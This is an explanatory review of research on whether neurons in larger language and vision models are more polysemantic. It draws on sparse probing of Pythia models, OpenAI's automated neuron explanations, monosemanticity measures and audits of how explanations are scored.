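These ratings are strong evidence that neurons can be badly mixed, but they don't support the claim that mixing increases with size. The model had only 512 neurons for a large and varied body of text. If superposition depends on the ratio of features to neurons, this model should be extremely crowded, and adding neurons should relieve the crowding. Its neurons also had the unusual task of going straight from the context to the next token, because a one-layer model has no later layer to refine the result.

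### Would more mixing lower the scores?

Rare features are the easiest to fit into a neuron but affect its score the least, which partly weakens the sparsity argument here.

Suppose a neuron's main feature activates it on one token in 10,000. In a larger model, ten more unrelated features also activate it, each just as strongly but on only one token in a million. An explanation that covers the main feature perfectly and misses the other ten would still score √(100/110), or about 0.95, over a very large body of text. With 1,000 such rare features, the score would fall to 0.30, and the top five excerpts would mostly show features unrelated to each other. Superposition could therefore cause a large drop, but only if larger models added hundreds of rare features to each neuron or added new features nearly as common as its old ones.

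The pattern across layers also fits this account poorly. Elhage and colleagues describe neurons in the early MLP layers of transformers as extremely polysemantic, as their theory predicts, because those neurons handle very sparse features. If polysemanticity were the main reason for low scores, early layers should have scored worst in OpenAI's study, but scores fell with depth.

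## Whether neurons are used differently in larger models

Researchers have also compared the neurons of small and large models without scoring any explanations. Many of these comparisons use Pythia, a family of open language models from EleutherAI. All the Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order for the same number of steps, so they differ mainly in size.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. The smallest had 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons, and the largest had 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons.

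### How many neurons a feature needs

Their method, sparse probing, measures how few neurons are enough to detect a feature. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. A sparse probe may use at most k neurons:

score = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + cₖhₖ + c₀

Here each h is the activation of a chosen neuron, and training sets the weights c. If the score is positive, the probe predicts that the feature is present.

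To find neurons that respond to French, for example, the researchers took passages from European Parliament proceedings in nine languages. They averaged each neuron's activations over a passage and trained a probe on 256 neurons to pick out the French passages. Then they dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, retrained the probe on the rest, and repeated this until one neuron was left.

They tested each probe on new text and calculated its F1 score:

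F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe that finds 60% of the French passages and is right 90% of the time when it predicts French has an F1 score of 0.72. If a probe does almost as well with one neuron as with 256, the model represents the feature sparsely.

On average, larger models represented features more sparsely, but this varied between kinds of features.

| Features | Change in larger models |
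|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | Fewer neurons are enough |
| Parts of speech, compounds such as "social security" | Little change |
| The simplest properties of the text | Some need more neurons |

Gurnee and colleagues think larger models learn rarer features and can also split a general neuron into several specific ones. A fact about a person may have its own neuron only in models above a certain size, while even the smallest model represents parts of speech. Where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals, a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons in the larger model, although each responds to a narrower range of text.

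Sparse probing suggests that many of the features tested need fewer neurons in larger models. If this were true of every feature and nothing else changed, each neuron would represent fewer features. But the method can't count the features a model stores, so the neurons could also represent rare features that nobody tested. It also finds only the smallest number of neurons that can detect a feature, and the model may use many more.

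### What a good probe can miss

A neuron can detect one feature almost perfectly and also respond to others. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that distinguished a compound such as "prime factors" from phrases that shared only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated word sequences. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but those titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section titles accounted for the rest.

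A test set usually omits a neuron's other triggers if they are rare. Suppose that paper titles and section titles each make up one token in 10,000, and that a neuron fires on both. A test with 1,000 tokens from paper titles and 3,000 random other tokens has about a 74% chance of containing no section titles. In that case the neuron gets a perfect F1 score, although half of its activity comes from section titles.

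Larger models also have more neurons for the probe to search. The largest Pythia model in the study has 43 times as many as the smallest, so the probe is more likely to find one that happens to fit the feature well.

A feature can be spread over several neurons without being in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports. A probe for athletes in general would need several of these neurons, even if each represented only one sport. The researchers could recognize this case because only one of the neurons fired for each athlete. They also found that the "ice hockey" neuron seemed to be about Canada.

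### Switching off a "French" neuron

Sparse probing finds neurons that predict a feature, but doesn't show whether the model relies on them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore set some of these neurons to zero on every token and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error). Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest.

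Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, repeated the experiment on Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and also found a smaller effect in larger models. They took this as a hint that monosemanticity declines with size, and proposed that having fewer monosemantic neurons is a key reason large models perform better.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. At all three sizes, switching off the neuron mainly affected French, so even the largest model had a neuron that looked monosemantic. But the largest model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, and switching off the neuron had an effect 40 times smaller there. If the processing of French is spread over the same share of neurons in both models, we would expect roughly this drop even if the number of jobs per neuron stayed the same.

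A larger model may also have several neurons that detect French, so that if one is missing, the others make up for it. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, but switching off any one of them had very little effect on the model's ability to state these facts. They suggest this kind of redundancy as one possible explanation.

To test their hypothesis, Wang and colleagues discouraged monosemantic neurons during training. At each step, they replaced the activation of the most monosemantic neuron with its average and reversed the training signal that would have strengthened it. This raised the average score of the language model BERT from 79.6 to 80.2 on a standard set of language tests, and to 80.5 after they tuned the method. The gains for three image classifiers were at most 0.3 percentage points.

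Even these small gains may come from interfering with neurons during training, whether or not that makes them less monosemantic. The researchers also tried a simpler method, which made the neurons of one image classifier slightly more monosemantic by their own measure, yet it still raised BERT's average to 79.8. The image classifier's accuracy was 85.1% with this method, with the untuned main method, and with no intervention.

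### Scores for monosemanticity

Wang and colleagues needed a measure that they could calculate quickly during training. They used the squared distance of an activation, z, from the neuron's average, divided by the variance:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

If a neuron's activations have an average of 1 and a variance of 4, an activation of 7 scores (7 − 1)² / 4 = 9. A monosemantic neuron's activation should stay near its average most of the time and move far from it only when the neuron's feature appears.

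In a follow-up paper, *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) first checked the measure on monosemantic neurons they had found by sparse probing. These neurons scored much higher on their own features than on other text. The researchers then compared 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each neuron, they used text with known labels, such as the language of the text, and found the label with the highest average score. These averages were clearly lower in larger models.

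They also used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistic to compare each neuron's scores on its top label with its scores on all the text. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. It fell as model size increased for all three sets of labels (languages, programming languages and sources of text).

This is more direct evidence of a decline than the "French" neuron, because it covers randomly chosen neurons. But both measures depend on the labels. The table below gives their values for four invented neurons that are either on or off, with nine equally common languages as the labels.

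| The neuron fires on | Average score on top language | K-S statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All French passages | 8.0 | 0.89 |
| One in ten French passages, such as those about fishing | 8.9 | 0.09 |
| All French and all Greek passages | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| One in ten passages in every language | 1.0 | 0 |

The K-S statistic is much lower for the neuron that responds to fishing in French than for the one that responds to two languages. If larger models split general neurons into narrower ones, as Gurnee and colleagues describe, this statistic would fall even if no neuron began responding to an additional feature.

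Splitting can't explain the fall in the average score, because the first two neurons have about the same score. The average would fall if more neurons responded to two languages, but also if more neurons were like the last one, which could have a single function unrelated to language. Nine languages are probably a smaller part of what a model with 524,288 neurons represents than of what a model with 12,288 does. So the decline is real, but it could mean that the labels fit larger models less well.

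A measure that doesn't use labels gives less consistent results. Gurnee and colleagues argued that superposition should give a neuron large input weights and a strongly negative bias. For example, suppose that features are evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions, and that a neuron has to output 1 for its own feature and 0 for the two next to it. With six features, its input weight vector must have a length of 2 and its bias must be −1. With 12 features, the length is about 7.5 and the bias about −6.5. The product of the length and the bias falls from −2 to about −48.

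Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, compared this product across models and found no clear relationship with size. By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion-parameter one, but the 1-billion-parameter model is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion-parameter one. GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL are more monosemantic than the smaller GPT-2 medium. They add that differences in training may make comparisons between models unreliable, although this applies less to the Pythia models.

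The product also has a weakness, because it measures how crowded the neuron's input is, which may differ from how many things the neuron responds to. In the circle example, the neuron has only one function, however many features there are.

Yan and colleagues also question whether monosemanticity holds models back. When they trained GPT-2 models on examples of preferred and rejected answers, neurons in the earlier layers became more monosemantic. Because this compares each model with itself before and after training, differences between models in size or data can't explain the change.

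### How many neurons a model needs for each token

In November 2026, inneratom-ai asked how many neurons a model can do without on each token. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, in which every token passes through all the neurons, and six used a mixture of experts.

For every token, the researchers kept the most strongly activated neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. They found the smallest share of neurons they could keep without raising the loss by more than 2.9%, a limit they took from a result Tigges and colleagues reported for a single model.

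In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs still rises:

36 × (21.5 / 37.9) ≈ 36 × 0.57 ≈ 20.5

The number of neurons per token rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Part of the increase comes from depth, because the smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number per layer also rises about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

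The other dense families show the same pattern over narrower size ranges. The last column below is a rough calculation from the smallest and largest models in each family.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase | Increase per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
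| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

In all four families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The rate of increase varies a lot between families, so the 20-fold rise in Gemma 3 isn't a general rule.

A fixed percentage rise in loss is also a stricter limit for a better model. For example, a 2.9% rise would be 0.087 for a small model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for a large model with a loss of 2. The large model has to stay closer to its original predictions, which may account for some of the extra neurons.

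Mixture-of-experts models are harder to compare. The larger of two such Granite models needed more neurons, but mostly because it has more layers. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has a shared expert, which processes every token, and they left it untouched. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared expert's neurons together with the others, the model needed 12% of its active neurons to stay within the limit, rather than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had kept.

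inneratom-ai also looked into why the neurons inside experts seem unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. One possible reason is that the router, the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts, has already sorted the text. If an expert receives mostly punctuation, the strongest activations of all its neurons will fall on a few punctuation marks, whatever else those neurons would respond to.

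To test this, the researchers sorted the same tokens into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of with the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens into groups. The researchers have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

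### Why few active neurons can still have many jobs

These counts describe how many neurons a model needs for one token. They don't measure how many jobs a neuron has, meaning how many kinds of token it responds to. For example, two neurons could each be active on 1% of tokens, with one firing only on a particular punctuation mark and the other firing on 100 unrelated things that each make up 0.01% of the text. Both would contribute equally to the count for an average token, even though the second has 100 times as many jobs.

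Sparse activity may make it easier for features to share a neuron, as it did in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. In Bricken and colleagues' experiment, neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. So if the proportion of active neurons falls as models grow, each neuron could represent either more features or fewer.

The shares show how often a model uses its neurons. If it needs 21.5% of them on the average token, it needs the average neuron on 21.5% of tokens. A neuron that responded only to the *Titanic* would be needed on far fewer. Some neurons may be important on almost every token and others on hardly any, or the count may include many weak activations that are hard to interpret. Either way, the average Gemma 3 neuron contributes to a smaller share of tokens in the largest model than in the smallest. This would fit neurons becoming more specialized, but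 also neurons that each serve several rare functions.

Some large models also have many unused neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study of the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the others detected particular tokens or short word sequences.

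The inactive neurons in those layers make it less likely that a shortage forces features to share neurons there, since one would expect the model to use more of the neurons if they were scarce. Features may still share neurons, because the inactive ones may have become stuck during training or may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

### Image models of different sizes

People can judge images quickly, so human tests of interpretability are easier to run on image models than on language models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine models using a psychophysical test, which measures how well people perform a perceptual task. They found that units in larger models were no easier to interpret. The models were chosen to be diverse, so they differed in more than size. The result counts against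 the idea that scale alone makes neurons less polysemantic, but it isn't evidence that scale makes them more polysemantic.

Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 are closer to a test of size alone, because they are all versions of one network. Cammarata found the neurons broadly readable at every size across the 300-fold range. If a shortage of neurons caused arbitrary mixing, it should have been worst in the smallest networks. Car neurons were general in the small networks and more specific in the large ones, the same splitting that Gurnee and colleagues describe in language models. But Cammarata's essay is informal and doesn't give scores for each size, and an image classifier probably has far fewer things to represent than a language model.

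Splitting could also lower explanation scores without making any neuron more polysemantic. Suppose a small model has one neuron that "words in capital letters" explains perfectly, while a larger model has separate, equally common neurons for abbreviations, constants and shouting. The phrase still covers everything each of the larger model's neurons responds to, but only a third of its predictions are correct for each neuron, so it would score about √(1/3), or 0.58. OpenAI had already noticed that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad, and this would lower scores more in a model with narrower neurons.

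## More abstract concepts as the cause

Scores might also fall because each neuron in a larger model represents a single concept that is harder to explain. OpenAI raised this possibility alongside polysemanticity in its announcement, saying that some neurons could represent single concepts that people don't understand or have no words for.

What a neuron responds to can also be easy to describe but hard to see in the text. In their 2024 study of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to a token's position, whatever the token is. "The first few tokens of a text" might describe such a neuron perfectly, but someone who looked only at the words it fires on would not see what they have in common.

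### Three kinds of hidden job

Some abstract concepts have names. OpenAI's researchers found neurons for similes, which can be about almost anything. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a six-layer language model that fires on many apparently unrelated tokens, as long as they belong to a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The neuron would look extremely polysemantic from a list of these tokens, but they all fit the description "a repeated sequence".

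Other concepts have no everyday name. Gurnee and colleagues found an example in the largest Pythia model they studied, a neuron that fires on every passive verb, on prepositions next to those verbs, and on past participles in phrases like "the letter written yesterday". A neuron in the next layer fires on most verbs but not on passive ones. A linguist could describe either neuron in a sentence or two, though probably not in a short phrase. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words for concepts like these, because humans and machines have different concepts.

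A neuron can also help predict a particular next word. GPT-2 large has a neuron that is crucial for predicting "an". The text before "an" can be about anything, so an explainer that looks for a shared topic will miss what the neuron does, even though "the next word is 'an'" is a very simple explanation.

### What abstraction predicts

If a neuron responds to one abstract concept, a single better phrase should recover most of the score lost to a poor explanation. Suppose a neuron fires only on historically wrong years, and one year in 20 in the scoring text is wrong. The explanation "years" covers everything the neuron responds to, but only 5% of its predicted activations are correct, so it scores about √0.05, or 0.22. "Historically wrong years" would score 1 if the simulator could apply it perfectly.

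A neuron that responds to 20 equally common, unrelated concepts would also score 0.22 if the explanation described one of them. But for this neuron, a better description of that concept wouldn't help, and adding a second concept would raise the score only to 0.32.

Abstract explanations are also harder for the simulator to apply. Applying "historically wrong years" requires information about when events happened, so a correct explanation could get a low score because the simulator can't identify which years are wrong.

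If the abstract neurons are in later layers, stronger explainers should help most there. OpenAI found that the average score over all neurons rises with the explainer's ability, which doesn't show whether later layers gain the most. People should also do much better than GPT-4 on concepts that have names, but human explanations scored only slightly higher than GPT-4's. So if abstraction is the main reason for the low scores in GPT-2 XL, most of the concepts must be ones that people couldn't identify either, or that the simulator couldn't apply.

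### Neuron puzzles

OpenAI tested explainers on neuron puzzles, which use made-up neurons. Researchers chose a concept for each neuron and wrote activations by hand to match it. The explainer was given the text and the activations and had to work out the concept. Each puzzle has one intended answer, so polysemanticity can't be the reason an explainer fails.

Lee and colleagues gave all 19 puzzles to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using OpenAI's original prompt and four others. They published GPT-4's answers to three puzzles, with three attempts for each prompt. The table gives the number of correct attempts for three of the five prompts.

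| The made-up neuron fires on | Activation after every token | Active tokens in brackets | Plain text, then a list of active tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual word substituted into a common idiom | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Historically wrong years | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Something being stopped, but only when negated | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Lee and colleagues report that, with the original prompt, GPT-4 described the last two neurons as responding to years in historical events and to verbs about stopping. These descriptions identified the visible category but missed the condition. OpenAI's researchers had noticed the same tendency toward broad explanations with real neurons, and had found a "don't stop" neuron among them.

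GPT-4 got all three concepts right on every attempt when the prompt listed the active tokens separately, so it was able to recognize them. But their abstraction made its explanations depend heavily on how the prompt presented the evidence.

These three puzzles may not be typical. For all 19 puzzles, Lee and colleagues measured how close each explanation was in meaning to the correct answer by comparing vectors that represent the two texts. With GPT-4, the average similarity was 0.856 for the original prompt and 0.866 for the one with a separate list. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.015 lower with each prompt. The differences between prompts were only borderline statistically significant. Similarity in meaning is also a lenient measure, because "years" and "wrong years" are close in meaning but would score 0.22 and 1 in the example above.

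For real neurons in GPT-2 XL, however, changing the prompt hardly affected the scores of GPT-4's explanations. If most low-scoring neurons were like the three puzzles, the better prompt should have raised their scores substantially. This is the best evidence here against the idea that the main problem is overlooked concepts that could be named. It isn't conclusive, because Lee and colleagues' simulator, a GPT-3.5 model, may have been unable to apply the better explanations.

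### Lists of trigger words

OpenAI also compared GPT-4's explanations with token-lookup tables. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, such a table stores a neuron's average activation on each token and predicts that average wherever the token appears, ignoring the surrounding text. OpenAI also had GPT-4 write explanations from the tokens at the top of each table.

Suppose a neuron fires on the word "like" in similes, and a third of the uses of "like" are similes. A token lookup table must predict the same activation for "I like tea" and "he ran like the wind", so it scores about √(1/3), or 0.58. The explanation "'like' in similes" could score 1. If the table scores badly on a neuron, that neuron may therefore be responding to something beyond the current token. Dan Mossing, one of the OpenAI researchers, found the simile neurons through comparisons with token baselines.

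If a neuron fires on the unrelated words "cat", "Tuesday" and "iron" in every context, a lookup table built from enough text will predict it perfectly, but a short phrase would do badly. Lookup tables can therefore help distinguish neurons with many trigger words from neurons that depend on context.

Foote and colleagues measured how well a version of these tables works in each layer of their six-layer model. They built each table from ten of the neuron's top excerpts, storing the highest activation seen on each token instead of the average, and tested it on ten others. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum.

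| Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 5 (last) | 0.20 | 0.81 |

Recall fell only slightly, so even in the last layer, most of the tokens that made a neuron fire were in its table. Precision fell by more than half, so neurons in later layers more often failed to fire on tokens in their tables, as one would expect if they depend more on context.

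Foote and colleagues also trimmed each passage from the left to check how much context a neuron needed to fire. Neurons in later layers needed more. One neuron in layer 4 responds to text that begins "category: reptiles" and later contains "idae", the ending of scientific family names such as Gekkonidae (geckos).

A neuron can depend on context without representing an abstract concept, though. Foote and colleagues also tried a table that required an exact match with the five preceding tokens. Its recall rose from 0.13 in the first layer to 0.26 in the last, which they attribute to later neurons needing longer and more specific context. If later neurons responded to more abstract concepts, exact matches should become rarer, because the same concept can appear in many different wordings. Some of the later neurons may instead respond to particular long phrases. A lookup table would also fail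 on a neuron with several functions that each depend on context.

Lee and colleagues report that the 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL that GPT-4 explained best, with scores between 0.83 and 0.98, are also mostly in the first few layers, with a spike in the second. Gurnee and colleagues found the strongest signs of superposition in early layers, so a simple trigger may matter more to a neuron's score than the amount of superposition in its layer. But the top 1,000 are only 0.3% of the model's neurons, so they may be exceptions in layers where most neurons are highly polysemantic.

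None of this connects abstraction to model size. Foote and colleagues expect their method to work less well on larger models, but they tested only one model. That model used SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons less polysemantic.

Neuron splitting may link model size to more abstract concepts. A lookup table can predict a neuron that responds to words in capitals, but not the narrower neurons that may replace it in a larger model, because only the context shows whether "MAX" is an abbreviation, a constant in code or shouting. Comparing how well lookup tables predict neurons across the Pythia models would show whether this happens often enough to matter.

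### Abstract neurons with short explanations

Abstraction can also make a neuron easier to explain. Fortune (2021) reported that OpenAI researchers had linked individual neurons in CLIP, a large image network, to single concepts. The best-known example in *Multimodal Neurons*, the paper about the network, is a neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. These images have little in common visually, so a description based on shapes and colors would need a long list, while the phrase "spiders and Spider-Man" covers them all.

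CLIP may be an unusually favorable case, because learning to match images with text rewards a network for grouping images in ways people already have words for.

Language models also have neurons for high-level properties that are easy to name. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia models that each activate almost only in French text, in code in the programming language Go, or in US Patent Office documents. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron fires on it only in Go code, so a lookup table from tokens to activations would predict this neuron poorly even though "Go code" describes it well.

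Even these neurons don't match their names exactly. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many code neurons stay inactive in comments. Gurnee and colleagues found the neurons using labeled text and didn't test whether a model could explain them, so their clear roles don't guarantee high explanation scores. The neurons do show that a property can be several steps removed from individual words and still have a short, fairly accurate description.

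High-level properties can also appear in early layers. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to properties of the surrounding text, such as whether it uses Commonwealth or American English. A first-layer neuron can use information from a whole passage because the layer's attention step comes before its neurons. Depth is therefore only a rough guide to how abstract a property a neuron tracks.

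### Telling a hard concept from a mixture

No existing score distinguishes a neuron with one hard-to-name concept from a neuron with several unrelated ones. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) comes closest, with a method that writes several descriptions of each unit and calculates a polysemanticity score from how diverse they are. One unit in layer 47 that earlier work had labeled monosemantic turned out to respond to several distinct concepts. But a neuron that responds only to repeated sequences would also get a high polysemanticity score if the explainer grouped the text that activates it by topic, because the descriptions would be diverse.

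A neuron can have high recall but low precision for a labeled feature, firing on every example of it but also on much else. Gurnee and colleagues note that such a neuron may be highly polysemantic or may represent something more general than the label. For example, their neuron for passive verbs, nearby prepositions and certain participles might represent one grammatical pattern or three related things. Choosing between these readings requires deciding how broad a concept can be.

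Inventing a word for the neuron's concept would get around the limits of English. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a way to do this for concepts in a set of examples. The researchers add a new word to a model and train only its embedding, the vector that represents the word, until the word captures the concept. They then ask the model to describe the word in English and replace the word with that description. If the model behaves the same way, the description has captured what the word does.

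One could adapt this to neurons by training a new word until a simulator that reads it can predict the neuron's activations. If the word worked and every English phrase failed, the neuron would be predictable in a way that short English explanations had missed. The new word could still stand for a mixture, such as "similes or Korean text", because nothing in the training would prevent that.

The same ambiguity affects the larger question of whether a model's activity consists of separate features at all. A comment on the LessWrong post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that existing techniques can't yet distinguish features that people can't interpret from the absence of such features.

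When researchers have a concept in mind, they can test it better with new examples. If a neuron responds to repeated sequences, it should fire when a researcher repeats an invented string of nonsense words, even though no such string was in its top excerpts. A list of the triggers seen so far doesn't predict that. But if nobody can grasp the concept, researchers wouldn't know which new examples to write.

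## A weak explanation method as the cause

Neurons in large models could be as easy to describe as those in small ones but score lower because OpenAI's 2023 method works less well on large models. Researchers have since found several faults in that method and its successors, some of which make scores too low and others too high.

### Explanations that depend on the text

An explanation based on top passages describes only the text the researchers happened to use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. The sentences came from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each unit they studied, they read the ten sentences that activated it most.

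On the Quora questions, unit 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone with only one of these sources would have found a clear pattern and no sign that it was incomplete. Across the four sources, the units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

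The researchers did the same for random directions. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single units, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. The four sources also occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so each contributes a different group of similar sentences.

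These units were entries of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence, not MLP neurons. Like the entries of a residual stream, they may be no more meaningful than random directions. The experiment gives a strong reason not to trust a pattern found in ten passages, but it is weaker evidence that the apparent meaning of MLP neurons changes from one dataset to another.

In OpenAI's study, this fault probably inflated the scores. The scoring excerpts came from the same body of text as the explainer's examples, so an explanation that held only for that text could still score well.

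Explanation scores also depend on which passages from a source the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues describe an autoencoder unit that responds to "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". An explanation based only on top examples described things that separate or protect, and scored 0.80 in fuzzing. An explanation based on random activating examples included "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.95. For another unit, which responds to descriptions of food and leftovers, top examples gave a score of 0.89 and random ones only 0.57, because the weaker examples hid the pattern. Over several hundred units, sampling from all levels of activation raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77.

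### High scores for explanations that fail an exact test

Read strictly, the explanation "days of the week" means that a neuron fires on every day of the week and on nothing else. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested OpenAI's best explanations against this strict reading. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8.

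For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. A sentence that didn't activate the neuron counted as a false positive. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that did activate the neuron, and used GPT-3.5 to check whether each passage fitted the explanation. Those that didn't fit counted as false negatives.

The average precision was 0.64, so the neurons failed to fire on 36% of the examples that fitted their explanations. The average recall was 0.50, so half of the examples they fired on didn't fit. The "days of the week" neuron missed a sentence about Thursday and fired on one about Philadelphia. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons.

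The test counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero. This makes high recall harder to achieve, because it includes weak activations that OpenAI's explanations were not meant to cover, but it makes high precision easier. For a neuron that is rarely active and either on or off, an explanation's score is roughly √(recall × precision). By that formula, these explanations would score about 0.57, well below the 0.8 or more they scored on top and random excerpts.

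Among the 300 neurons, higher explanation scores didn't go with higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). But all the explanation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range could hide a moderate relationship.

In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for scoring explanations. In one test they deleted half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and in another they added extra labels, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score both times. Only five passed, including F1 and plain Pearson correlation, but not the top-and-random version of Pearson correlation.

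Newer evaluations often test separately for descriptions that are too broad and too narrow. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured language for descriptions, uses one test for each. Some newer tests are still lenient. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), a language model is given a description and writes some examples that should activate the feature and some that shouldn't. The description passes if the first group has the higher average activation. The description "animals" would probably pass for a neuron that fires only on pets, since some of the animals in the examples would be dogs and cats.

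Huang and colleagues also used interventions to test whether neurons affect the model's output as their explanations imply. They chose tasks that the model already solved, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They recorded the activations of selected neurons when the prompt contained the year 2000, and inserted them into the run with 2023. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

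The tasks involved numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time, which together cover the explanations of about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of those in the model. For each concept, the researchers ranked the neurons by explanation score and intervened on the top 1%, then the top 6%, and so on up to all of them. On most tasks, these neurons changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen ones, and they changed it more often only for numbers.

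Choosing neurons by how closely their activations matched the concept's tokens was simpler and worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. GPT-4's explanations had therefore missed neurons that could be found. But the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, so the test can't confirm or refute the explanation of any one neuron.

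### How far better tools raise the scores

The audit shows that OpenAI's top scores were too high, but not why most scores were low. If poor explanations were the main reason, a better explainer should raise the scores considerably.

Choi and colleagues' explanations of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.38 when scored with a prompted simulator like OpenAI's, compared with 0.15 for GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The difference of 0.23 doesn't measure the effect of the explainer alone, because they didn't run OpenAI's original GPT-4 procedure on the same neurons. They also used a different subject model, far more text and a different mix of scoring excerpts, and kept the best of 25 explanations for each neuron pole. Their scores stayed above 0.15 even when they used OpenAI's format, with an activation after every token.

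Llama-3.1-8B has more than five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, yet its neurons scored more than twice as high. Differences in method, text and architecture can therefore outweigh any effect of size over this range.

Choi and colleagues also compared their explainer with the best of four human experts, who saw the same top passages, could check each description with the simulator, and wrote about three descriptions per neuron.

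| Simulator | Trained explainer | Human expert | Neurons on which the explainer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted, as in OpenAI's method | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The trained simulator may favor the explainer because it learned from similar descriptions. The prompted simulator doesn't have that bias, and the explainer still scored slightly higher with it. Both had trouble with the same neurons. Better short phrases would therefore probably not recover most of the missing score. The rest could come from the neurons, the limits of short phrases, or the simulator.

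Choi and colleagues' results also weaken the idea that later layers are always harder to explain. In Llama, the average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises. The researchers saw the same pattern with three explainers, though they used the same simulator each time. If depth caused the fall in OpenAI's scores, the reason may be specific to the GPT-2 models or to the 2023 method.

Newer subject models don't always score well. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports average scores of 0.15 for visual neurons and 0.19 for text neurons in InternVL 2.5, a model that processes images and text. The scoring used only inputs that strongly activated each neuron, so explanations got no credit for separating active inputs from inactive ones, which is the easier part of the task. Giving the explainer random examples instead of strongly activating ones lowered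 the score for text neurons to 0.10.

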